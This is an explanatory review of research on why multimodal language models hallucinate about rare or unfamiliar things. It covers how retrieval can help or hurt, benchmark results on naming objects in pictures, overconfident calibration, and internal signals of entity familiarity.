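# Hallucination about unfamiliar concepts in multimodal language models, and whether retrieved knowledge reduces or worsens it

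## What is meant by hallucination about an unfamiliar concept, and what is retrieval?

Multimodal language models take in images, video or sound as well as text. They can describe a photograph or answer questions about a recording fairly reliably when the subject appears often in their training data. They often give wrong answers about rarer subjects, in the same fluent and confident wording as right ones. Researchers call such answers hallucinations. A common remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a store of outside material for something relevant to the question and adds it to the model's input before the model answers.

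An example in *VAT-KG* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows retrieval both failing and succeeding. The researchers gave a clip of a musical instrument to VideoLLaMA2, a vision-audio model, which processes pictures or video together with sound. Without retrieved knowledge, the model failed to describe the instrument. The researchers then supplied entries from *M²ConceptBase* (2023), a store of concepts with pictures and written descriptions. These entries fitted the scene badly and, by the researchers' account, reinforced the hallucination. With entries from VAT-KG, the researchers' own store, which draws on videos with sound, the model correctly identified a synthesizer producing music. This is a single example chosen by the people who built VAT-KG, so it doesn't show how often either outcome occurs.

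An unfamiliar concept is a thing, kind, sound or named entity that appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. Most researchers cannot search the training data of the models they test, so they have to do some guesswork about which concepts qualify. In choosing a small set of hard cases, Park and colleagues gave a tiltrotor aircraft, an electric organ and a locomotive as examples of challenging concepts. Locomotives are not rare, but a particular model may still do badly on them.

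### From pixels and sound waves to an answer

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that most multimodal models share. An encoder turns the image or sound into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its content. A connector, often a very small network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens, the word-sized pieces of text it works with. The language model then receives the picture, sound and question as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

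*MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-audio model with about 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of them are in its language model, Qwen3-8B. The model cuts an image into slices. An image encoder with 0.4 billion parameters turns each slice into 1,024 tokens, which a connector reduces to 64. An audio encoder with 0.3 billion parameters produces 50 tokens for each second of sound, which a second connector reduces to 10. The language model therefore receives one image slice and ten seconds of sound as 164 tokens, which must preserve any detail that distinguishes one instrument from a similar one.

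The way such a model is trained explains why it can hold facts about a thing and still fail to name it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*. Developers take an image encoder and a language model that have already been trained separately, freeze both, and train only the connector on captioned pictures from the web. They then train on instructions about images, paired with suitable responses. Captioned pictures are much scarcer than plain text, so a model may have a good deal of stored knowledge about an instrument (facts it can recall from its trained weights) even though its training included almost no pictures or recordings of it.

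Some newer models have no separate encoders. Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling feed small patches of pixels and short windows of sound into the language model with very little processing. Harwath and colleagues tested whether something like an encoder forms inside these models anyway. They paired the same recording with different text and pictures and compared the model's internal representations of the sound. In Gemma, changing the text and picture hardly affected these representations in the first 12 of 48 layers, much as if a separate encoder had produced them. Dividing the process into encoding and answering is therefore still a fair description, even for models that weren't designed that way.

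### Three errors under one name

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate this with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A model is asked where Holmes lives and answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would object that the answer contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general knowledge would call it true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose that every test name its reference (a document, an image, the facts of the world) and state which source takes priority when two disagree.

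The literature has standard terms for two types of hallucination. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which concerns text-only models, separates faithfulness hallucination, where the output departs from the input or from itself, from factuality hallucination, where it departs from real-world facts, as when an answer credits Thomas Edison with the telephone. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) applies the distinction to images, where an answer may contradict the picture or world knowledge. This division is too coarse for unfamiliar concepts because a wrong name can contradict both at once. The two types also overlap in their causes, since the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists weak visual ability among the sources of factuality errors. It is more useful to ask at what stage the error arose.

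A model may describe something that is not there. In *M³KG-RAG*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) report that a model included a keyboard player in its description of a clip showing a stage performance with bagpipes and drums. Much of the research on images concerns such errors, along with wrong details and wrong relations between objects. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) sorts them by object, attribute and scene. These errors can occur even when the image shows nothing rare. In the examples from Bai and colleagues, the model mentions benches, a fence and some clouds that are not in the photograph.

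A model can also hallucinate by misnaming something that is in the image. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, showed a model a photograph of Mukden Palace, in the Chinese city of Shenyang. When asked where the building was, the model answered Beijing, and on a follow-up question it identified the building as the Forbidden City. The Forbidden City is in Beijing, so the model had recalled a correct fact about the wrong palace.

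A model can also recognize what a photograph shows and still get a fact about it wrong. In another of their examples, the photograph showed a Pale Tussock Moth, which is native to Asia and Europe, and the model gave its native area as the East Coast of North America. Yet it answered yes when the researchers asked whether this was a Pale Tussock Moth. Their recognition test was fairly lenient, because a model passed if it accepted the true name and rejected three others that they drew at random from the same group. This is easier than producing the name unprompted, so some of the errors they classify as occurring after recognition may also involve unreliable identification.

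Answering a question about a pictured or heard entity thus takes two steps, recognition (working out what it is) and recall (remembering facts about it). *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced 76.3% of four models' errors on one set of image questions to recognition. Which step fails affects what kind of search can help. If the model recognizes a moth but doesn't know its range, a text search for the moth's name can supply it. If the model mistakes Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City, a text search for "Forbidden City" returns accurate material about the wrong building, and only a search that starts from the photograph has a chance of correcting the mistake.

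### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the full name for fetching outside material and adding it to the input before a model answers. For a video with sound, the VAT-KG system works like this:

1. It embeds the query. An encoder turns the clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the clip in such a way that similar items lie close together. Park and colleagues use one encoder for video and another for sound, and join the two lists end to end when a question needs both.
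2. It finds the nearest stored items. The store holds an embedding for every item, and the software looks for those at the smallest distance from the query. For a query q and an item x with n numbers each, the distance is d(q, x) = √((q₁ − x₁)² + … + (qₙ − xₙ)²). The system keeps at most five items and ignores any beyond a fixed distance.
3. It adds their text to the input. Each stored clip has a link to a short statement in three parts, of the form (quokka, is a, mammal), and to written descriptions of the concepts in it. A store of such triplets is a knowledge graph.
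4. The model generates an answer from the clip, the question and the added text together. Its weights do not change, so nothing carries over to the next question.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. A query at (3, 4) is at distance 1 from a synthesizer clip at (3, 5) and at distance 5 from a bagpipe clip at (0, 0), so the system adds the synthesizer's description to the input. In *M²ConceptBase*, the added text is only the retrieved concept's name and description, next to the question "What is it?".

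Many stores contain only text, and a system can match a picture to a paragraph only if both have embeddings in a shared embedding space. Developers create this space by training an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures, so that matching pictures and captions have nearby embeddings and mismatched ones are far apart. CLIP provides a widely used space for images and text, and CLAP provides one for sound and text. With a space like CLIP's, a system can use a photograph of a synthesizer to find a written entry on synthesizers directly.

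Matches between different media are often loose. *M³KG-RAG*, by Park and colleagues, describes a "modality gap" in which distances between a video and a text are not on the same scale as distances between two videos, and searching text embeddings with a video often returns off-topic entries. Their system, like VAT-KG, compares video with video and sound with sound, then follows the links to the text. This avoids the gap but requires a store that contains a similar recording.

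Both approaches still rely on encoders, which are limited by their own training data. An instrument that is rare in the language model's training data may well be rare in the encoder's too, so the search may be least reliable when it is most needed. Park and colleagues say their system is limited on queries that fall outside what its encoders were trained on. Retrieval recall, the share of questions for which the search returns the entry or fact needed for the answer, is a useful measure of this problem.

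A retrieved result that is nearly right can be worse than one that is obviously irrelevant. One clip in *M³KG-RAG* shows a man playing an electric guitar. The older VAT-KG system retrieved a triplet that connected a musician with an acoustic guitar, and the model described an acoustic guitar. For this clip, the paper compares two retrieval systems but gives no answer produced without retrieval, so the triplet may have caused the mistake or only failed to prevent it. The answer "acoustic guitar" is faithful to the retrieved text but is a hallucination when checked against the video. This is a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between what a model stores, what it perceives and what it was given to read. *M³KG-RAG* prompts the model to treat retrieved triplets as optional hints and to ignore any that contradict the video or sound.

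### Did hallucination fall?

When a method is said to "reduce hallucinations by 40%", Liu and colleagues ask what the figure measures. The choice of measure can determine whether retrieval appears to help, even when everyone agrees on which answers are wrong.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions about unfamiliar things, a model without retrieval answers 40 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines the other 30, for instance by saying that it does not know. With retrieval, it answers 55 correctly and 35 incorrectly, and declines 10.

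| Measure | How to compute it | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | wrong ÷ all | 30% | 35% |
| Error share among attempted answers | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 43% | 39% |
| Truthfulness score, out of 100 | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all | 10 | 20 |

Hallucination rose by the measure in the top row, but the other two measures improved. All three figures are correct. Wrong answers among all questions is the relevant measure for someone worried about the number of false statements, although a model could bring it to zero by declining every question. The error share describes how far to trust the answers a model does give. The truthfulness score, used in the visual question-answering benchmark CRAG-MM, averages 1 for each right answer, 0 for each abstention and minus 1 for each wrong answer.

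Under that scoring, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Retrieval in the example adds 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so it helps overall as long as a wrong answer does less than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true when naming instruments in home videos, but plainly not when deciding whether a wild mushroom is edible.

The totals also conceal what happened to individual questions. Running the same 100 questions both ways gives this picture:

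| Without retrieval | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval | Declined with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 35 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 | 0 | 30 |
| Declined | 8 | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 35 | 10 | 100 |

On the 70 questions that the model attempted both times, retrieval corrected 12 wrong answers and made 5 right ones wrong, so errors fell from 30 to 23. But the retrieved text also led the model to attempt 20 questions it had previously declined, and it got 12 of them (60%) wrong. These newly attempted questions account for the entire overall rise in errors.

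Different changes could produce the same totals. Suppose retrieval had left every right answer unchanged and corrected the same 12 wrong ones, but had turned 3 of the declined questions into right answers and 17 into wrong ones. The result would again be 55 right, 35 wrong and 10 declined. That system would only need to change when it declines, whereas the system in the table also needs protection against misleading text.

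Much of the work on sound and video does not report these counts. Park and colleagues mostly use a model-as-judge score, in which a second language model compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it 0 to 5 points, rescaled to 100. This suits open descriptions, which are seldom simply right or wrong. However, the score can rise when an answer gains correct details, even if it still contains the same false claim.

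## How often do models misname what they do not recognise, and where does the error arise?

Many benchmarks mix recognition errors with recall errors, so their scores do not show how often models misname things. In *WorldVQA*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) aimed to measure naming alone. They work at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models.

### A test of naming alone

WorldVQA consists of 3,500 pictures, each with a short question such as "What bird is in the picture?" (a chestnut shortwing). About two thirds of the questions are in English and the rest in Chinese. They cover nine categories, including species, buildings, vehicles, logos and film stills. The researchers left out questions that required arithmetic or a second fact. They also avoided pictures with labels or watermarks, which a model could read, and pictures that could reasonably show something else. They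 compared every picture with two large collections of web images, LAION and Common Crawl, removed near-copies, and took new pictures from video screenshots. A model therefore gains little from having memorized a particular photograph and its caption.

To be marked correct, an answer must be at least as specific as the reference, so "dog" is marked wrong for a photograph of a Bichon Frise. This stops models from scoring well with vague answers, but it also means that some answers marked wrong are true. Zhou and colleagues report that models often answered "flower" when the question asked for a species. They present the benchmark as a measure of hallucination, but its errors include these vague answers as well as false ones.

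These were the results for five of the 16 models at release. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 52.0% | −4.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 51.6% | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 59.8% | −23.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 66.6% | −38.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 59.2% | −34.7 |

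The totals leave out pictures of people because several commercial models refuse to name them. In the remaining eight categories, every model gave more wrong answers than right. GPT-5.1 named fewer things correctly than GPT-5.2 but declined to answer three times as often, so it made fewer errors and has the better truthfulness score. Most of the other models hardly ever declined, which has more to do with their training than with their ability to recognise images.

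The scores are useful for comparing models on hard material but are a poor guide to everyday use, so they do not show that Gemini 3 Pro misnames half of what people photograph. Zhou and colleagues tested their candidate questions on five unnamed leading models, discarded the questions that all five got right, and removed some of the other easy ones. All five models had failed 28% of the questions in the finished benchmark, so any of the five would score at most about 72% unless its answers changed between runs.

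The two leading models also helped make the test. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each picture supported its answer, and Kimi and GPT models suggested some entities. If Gemini rejected pictures it could not match to the right name, the selection may have favored it slightly.

Scores have risen since. In July 2026 Kimi (2026), the Moonshot team behind the benchmark, published results on a variant called ForceAnswer, whose name suggests that models cannot decline to answer. Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7%, Kimi K3 51.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 39.1% and GPT-5.5 38.5%. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026), a page that collects published scores, lists 53.0% for ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro in October, from ByteDance's own test. The best of these models still got more than four in ten questions wrong, though newer ones may do better.

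The variants are not strictly comparable, but the differences between models are large enough to be informative. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 38.1% of the questions it attempted. Opus 4.8 was barely better, and Fable 5 was far ahead of both.

Questions that ask for more than a name are about as hard as those that ask only for a name. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) tested models on visual questions of this kind without letting them look anything up. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 57.1% correctly, and the best open model, Qwen3.5-122B, answered 54.2%. Larger models did better within both the Gemini and Qwen3.5 families.

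### Rarity and accuracy

If misnaming comes from thin training data, it should become more common as things become rarer. WorldVQA provides some support for this, but its grades measure difficulty and not rarity itself. A question is easy if more than three of the five trial models got it right, medium if one or two did, and hard if none did. (The paper does not say what became of questions that exactly three got right.)

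Zhou and colleagues checked whether harder questions have rarer answers by looking up each answer's frequency rank in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a large collection of captioned pictures. Answers to easy questions clustered among the most frequent terms, while answers to medium questions tended to be rarer, and those to hard questions rarer still.

Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* says that the benchmark lets researchers measure how performance declines as knowledge becomes more obscure. Neither it nor the paper gives accuracy at each level of rarity, so it is clear that performance declines with rarity, but not by how much. Word frequency is also a rough proxy for how often a thing appears in pictures. For example, one of the answers is the film *Your Name*, whose title consists of two very common words.

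The scores by category are harder to interpret because they are F-scores, which combine accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those attempted. For models that rarely decline to answer, the F-score is close to accuracy on all questions.

| Category | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 59.4 | 64.8 | 54.9 | 40.8 |
| Brands | 52.4 | 52.6 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
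| Objects | 48.1 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 26.6 |
| Transportation | 45.1 | 47.4 | 43.5 | 30.7 |
| Entertainment | 47.6 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 24.8 |
| Geography | 44.7 | 46.8 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| Culture | 47.2 | 43.0 | 34.1 | 26.7 |
| Nature | 45.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 24.3 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that models do well on sports and brands because the web has so much material about them. They call the models "pop-culture savvy" but weak on nature and human heritage. The entertainment scores do not fit this explanation. Films and games are also widely covered on the web, yet entertainment was the worst of the eight categories for ten of the 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.5. The individual characters may still be rare. For example, one question asks for Bayle the Dread, a video game character. Sports questions may also be easier to guess. There are only about 140 of them, and some ask for an event, such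 as the floor exercise, where few answers are possible.

Better evidence comes from research on encoders. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) concerns models of the CLIP type, which do not hold conversations. The researchers could search the training data, a set of about 400 million captioned pictures. They counted how often the captions mention each of 1,000 kinds of object and sorted the kinds into 25 groups of 40 by frequency. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency:

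accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of mentions)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data, so every tenfold increase in mentions adds the same number of points. In a hypothetical case where going from 100 mentions to 1,000 added eight points, gaining another eight would require reaching 10,000 mentions, and eight more would require 100,000. A slightly larger collection of web pictures would therefore add few points for a rare instrument or moth.

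The researchers also showed the model pictures of rare concepts more often during training. Its accuracy on those concepts rose above that of a comparison model that had seen twice as many samples in total, and it lost very little accuracy on common concepts. Because the researchers changed the frequency directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that exposure affects accuracy. But some frequent kinds of object still had low accuracy, so frequency cannot be the only cause.

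Researchers can seldom search the training data of chat models, so *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) used the frequency of emotion words in Google Books instead. How common an emotion's name is, in English and in Chinese, correlated with how well Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognized that emotion in people. But books are a distant proxy for captioned pictures, and rarely named emotions may also be subtler and harder for anyone to see.

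Pictures of recent events are an extreme case, because they may be newer than a model's training data. *Worldwide LiveVQA* (2026) tested 15 models on such material, and without search they did little better than chance. In the same study, further training on the new material improved recall, but rewording the question, or rotating or flipping the picture, could undo the gain. A model can therefore learn to answer one question about one picture without learning to recognize its subject in general.

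### High confidence in wrong names

Wrong names would do less harm if models signaled their doubt. Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking several models for a best guess on each WorldVQA question together with a confidence from 0 to 100%. They sorted the answers into bins by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

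ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 80 of the answers with 95% confidence, and 45% of those are right. It gives the other 20 with 50% confidence, and 30% of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 50 and 20 points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 points. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

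Gemini 3 Pro's error was 44.0 points. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest error, at 37.9, followed by GPT-5.1 at 42.3. Two versions of Qwen3-VL-235B had errors of 64.8 and 69.0 points. Gemini stated a confidence of at least 95% on more than 85% of the questions. Its accuracy in the main test was about 47%, so even if all its right answers were in this group, only about 56% of the group could have been right.

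Models were still more likely to be right when they stated higher confidence. Zhou and colleagues also measured the slope, which is how much accuracy rises with confidence and would ideally be 1. For Kimi K2.5 it was 0.55, so an answer given with 20 points more confidence was on average about 11 points more likely to be right. For the two Qwen models it was about 0.25. Only GPT-5.1 made real use of low confidence values, though its slope was still just about 0.4. The prompt may have contributed to the overconfidence, since it asked for "as much detail as possible" and for a guess in every case. But it did not ask for high confidence in the guess, so a model could have given 10%.

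### Objects that do not exist

When a model gives a wrong name on WorldVQA, it may never have learned the thing, or it may have learned it and failed to recall it. Invented objects remove this ambiguity because no model can have memorized them. Mo, Li and colleagues used such objects in *Multimodal Large Language Model Meets New Knowledge* (March 2024). They asked ChatGPT to describe animals and fruits that combine the features of two or three real ones, had an image generator draw them, and picked 84 good pictures by hand. They then showed the pictures to LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4.

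When asked what animal or fruit was in the picture, all three models named a familiar one and expressed no doubt. They called an elephant with an eagle's wings an elephant. The models agreed on 52 of the 64 animals but on only 7 of the 20 fruits. For a cross between an apricot, a passion fruit and a citrus fruit, the three answers were peach, orange and apricot.

Longer descriptions contained more elaborate errors. When shown a single creature that was part parrot and part leopard, MiniGPT-4 described a jaguar on a branch with a green parrot on its back. The model had detected both sets of features but attributed them to two separate animals in a plausible scene.

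In a last test, Mo and colleagues told the models that the creature was a combination and asked for its components. The models identified between 50% and 65% of them, so some of the relevant information had been available to the models, but they did not give it when asked an ordinary question.

Mo and colleagues call the study preliminary, and they judged most of the answers themselves. The models are also several generations old, so the results may not apply to current ones. The invented animals were made of familiar parts, so they were not wholly unfamiliar, and "elephant" is a reasonable answer to a question that allows for only one animal. Still, the study illustrates a plausible way for a model to produce a wrong name, by choosing the nearest familiar thing and discarding whatever does not fit.

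### Names that models know but do not recall

With real entities, researchers can check whether a model had the knowledge that seemed to be missing. Min and colleagues did this for four open models with 9 to 30 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. All four are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The researchers used the 1,257 test questions of ViQuAE, a benchmark of factual questions about things identified only by a picture. A question of this kind might be "When was this tower built?" under a photograph of the Eiffel Tower.

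Min and colleagues used another language model to judge, from the reasoning behind each wrong answer, whether the model had misidentified the entity. On this basis, they attribute 76.3% of errors to recognition. When they replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of those failed questions correctly. Multiplying the two averages gives about 65%, so in roughly two thirds of all errors, the models could answer correctly once given the name.

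This figure is high partly because of the choice of questions. The models had evidently learned a lot about the entities in ViQuAE from text, even when they could not recognize them in a picture. For an obscure species or a village shrine, the name alone would probably help less often, because the model may have no facts associated with it.

Min and colleagues next asked what brings a name to mind. They noticed that successful reasoning often mentions one telling detail. In a painting of two bearded men, a pair of keys identifies Saint Peter, while a model that sees only robes and a book may settle for two scholars. To test this, they proceeded as follows:

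1. They asked each model to name the entity in a picture eight times and kept only the pictures that it got right between one and seven times.
2. For each of these, they took one chain of thought that ended in a wrong name and found the point where the first wrong candidate appeared.
3. Just before that point, they inserted a distinctive clue, a further general description of the picture, or nothing.
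4. They let the model continue from there eight times and counted the right answers.

The clue raised accuracy by 13.3 points over inserting nothing, and the general description raised it by 2.1. When the researchers inserted the text after the wrong candidate, the clue still raised accuracy by 7.2 points, but the description did not improve it (−0.7 points).

The clues did not contain the name and the model's weights did not change, so if a mention of keys leads a model to Saint Peter, it must already have stored the connection between them. Some apparent gaps in a model's knowledge are therefore failures of recall. The general description had only a weak effect, so the benefit did not come simply from having more text about the picture. Similarly, in *Beyond Entity Recognition*, GPT-4o answered 27.3% of the questions with the picture but only 10.1% with a written description in its place.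 Ordinary descriptions tend to leave out the details that identify a thing.

The first step selected only entities that a model had named correctly at least once in eight tries, so the model very likely had knowledge of them. It excluded those that a model got wrong all eight times, which would include most truly unfamiliar concepts. The 13.3 points therefore do not estimate how many seemingly unknown entities models have hidden knowledge of.

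The clues were also unusually good, because a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed them after seeing the correct answer, and the researchers kept only those from which GPT-6 Luna could name the entity without the picture. A model looking at the picture unaided has to find such a detail and recognize that it matters.

Training models to look for these details helped only a little. Min and colleagues rewarded two small Qwen models for mentioning a clue in their reasoning. On the English part of WorldVQA, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 19.0% for the smaller model and from 20.5% to 22.3% for the larger. Training on right answers alone achieved about half this gain or less. The training pictures showed none of the tested entities, so the models must have improved by making better use of what they already knew.

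But about four in five answers were still wrong. By the researchers' own method, only 30.4% of these pictures contain a usable clue. Before training, the larger model was right on 30.3% of those pictures and 16.3% of the rest. For rare things, missing knowledge is probably the larger problem, and looking more closely at the picture cannot supply it. Min and colleagues take a similar view, and describe broader training data and better reasoning as complementary.

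### Recognized in the picture, but answered less well

A model that correctly recognises an entity in an image may still fail to recall some of what it knows about it. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compared questions that named an entity, such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?", with questions that showed a photograph of the same entity instead. They first asked each model to name the person, landmark, painting or logo in the picture and kept only the entities that it named correctly. All the entities were popular, as measured by page views.

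| Model | Entities named correctly | Accuracy with picture | Accuracy with name | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (CLIP encoder) | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B (SigLIP encoder) | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% | 4.3 |

Each row covers a different set of entities, so the gaps are more informative than the accuracies. Recognition was a serious obstacle here too, since even Qwen2-VL named only a fifth of the 15,395 entities in the full collection.

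Cohen and colleagues attribute the gap to the order in which a model processes information. Its input passes through a fixed stack of layers. A name in the question is available from the first layer, but the model has to identify who is in a picture before it can recall anything about them. To find out when the model identifies the entity, the researchers ran it on a picture of one entity and copied its internal representation of the image at a given layer into a run on a picture of another. If the model then named the first entity, the later layers were still taking the identity from the image, and if it named the second, the identity had already passed to the rest of the input.

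In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the change came at around layer 20, past the midpoint at layer 16. In the two LLaVA-MORE models, it came at layers 17 and 24. This leaves few layers for recalling the fact. A common mistake fits this explanation. When asked for a person's spouse or parent, the models often named the person in the picture instead, as if too few layers remained after recognition to recall the relative.

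The explanation remains a hypothesis, and the gap may be shrinking. It was smaller in the larger LLaVA model and smallest in Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the image encoder instead of leaving it frozen. These older models answered directly. A reasoning model can first write "this is Robin Williams" and then continue from the written name, which should give it the advantages of the text version. Min and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which step-by-step prompting had mixed results across models. But in their own tests on reasoning models, fewer than a quarter of the errors occurred after the model had recognized the entity.

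## Why does a model answer instead of saying that it does not know?

Most of the models tested on WorldVQA named something in nearly every picture, usually with high confidence, although they were wrong at least half the time. Researchers have proposed three main reasons why models rarely decline to answer. A model may have an internal signal that a subject is unfamiliar, but one too weak to stop it from answering. Its training may have taught it to answer questions about things it never learned. And the tests that developers use to compare models mostly reward guessing. All three may be true, since tests influence training and training shapes the internal signals. Most of the evidence comes from questions in text, so it applies to pictures and sounds only by analogy.

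### A signal for unfamiliar names

A language model represents each token as a vector at every layer, and the vector holds the information computed about that token so far. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched these vectors for a sign of whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

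The individual numbers in such a vector have no obvious meaning, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the model's vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, each a is the strength of that direction in x, and b is a constant. Training keeps the rewritten vector close to the original, while a penalty on the strengths keeps most of them at zero. Only a few directions are active for any one token, so researchers can often work out what a direction represents from the words that activate it.

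Ferrando and colleagues scored each direction by the share of unknown entities that activated it minus the share of known ones, or the reverse. A direction that was active for 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. The best directions separated known from unknown entities for all four kinds of entity and were in the middle layers. One was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and another for the real names they imitate.

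A direction can track unfamiliarity without having any effect on the answer. To test for an effect, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's vectors while it runs:

new x = x + αd

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, instead of declining the question.

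These pushes were strong, about twice the length of the vectors they changed, so they do not show how the model behaves without intervention. In another test, which is more informative about normal behavior, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. Ordinary refusals therefore seem to depend on this direction, at least in the smaller model. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

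The sparse autoencoders were trained on Gemma 2 before its chat training, but the directions they found also controlled refusals in the chat-trained model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training used an existing signal. If so, a model could have the signal without having learned to decline to answer.

### Unfamiliarity without refusal

Later work found models of this kind. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked models questions in Polish about athletes, writers, musicians and cities. The questions covered 1,200 real entities at ten levels of popularity, measured by page views on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vector at the end of the question, before the answer begins. The table shows how well the probe separated real from invented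 entities, and how often the largest model in each of four families declined to answer.

| Model | Probe score | Declined, real entities | Declined, invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0 of 1,200 answers | 0 of 400 answers |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |

The probe score is the chance that a randomly chosen real entity ranks above a randomly chosen invented one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier given only the spelling of the names scored 0.79. Part of the signal may therefore reflect how natural a name looks, but not all of it.

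Three of the four models never declined to answer, even though their vectors distinguished real names from invented ones about as well as Gemma's did. Qwen3-14B answered every question, though it was mostly right about only 7 of 240 real entities. Gemma's refusals did not closely match what it knew. It declined more than half the time when asked about people but only 3% of the time when asked about cities, and when it did answer, it was usually wrong. Brzezinka describes this pattern of refusals as a policy of caution about biographies in addition to the familiarity signal.

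His results also suggest that familiarity can be a matter of degree, rather than a strict division into known and unknown. The probe's score rose with an entity's popularity in Bielik and PLLuM, which had extensive training on Polish text, but hardly did so in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. A model may therefore recognize that a name is real without having any useful facts about it.

On Gemma-4-12B, steering had a stronger effect than in the earlier study. Brzezinka computed a familiarity direction from the difference between the model's average vectors for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Pushing one way along this direction raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing the other way reduced the rate for unfamiliar athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies instead. Random directions of the same size produced garbled text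 and no refusals. But the study covered only one model and one kind of entity, with 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes he had used to compute it.

Telling a model that it may decline does not solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Asking a model whether it knows something may not help much either. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested what 36 models could recall about thousands of people, tools and other named entities. They found that a model's reports about its own knowledge reflected how prominent a subject was likely to be in training text, rather than what that model could recall.

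### An early push to answer

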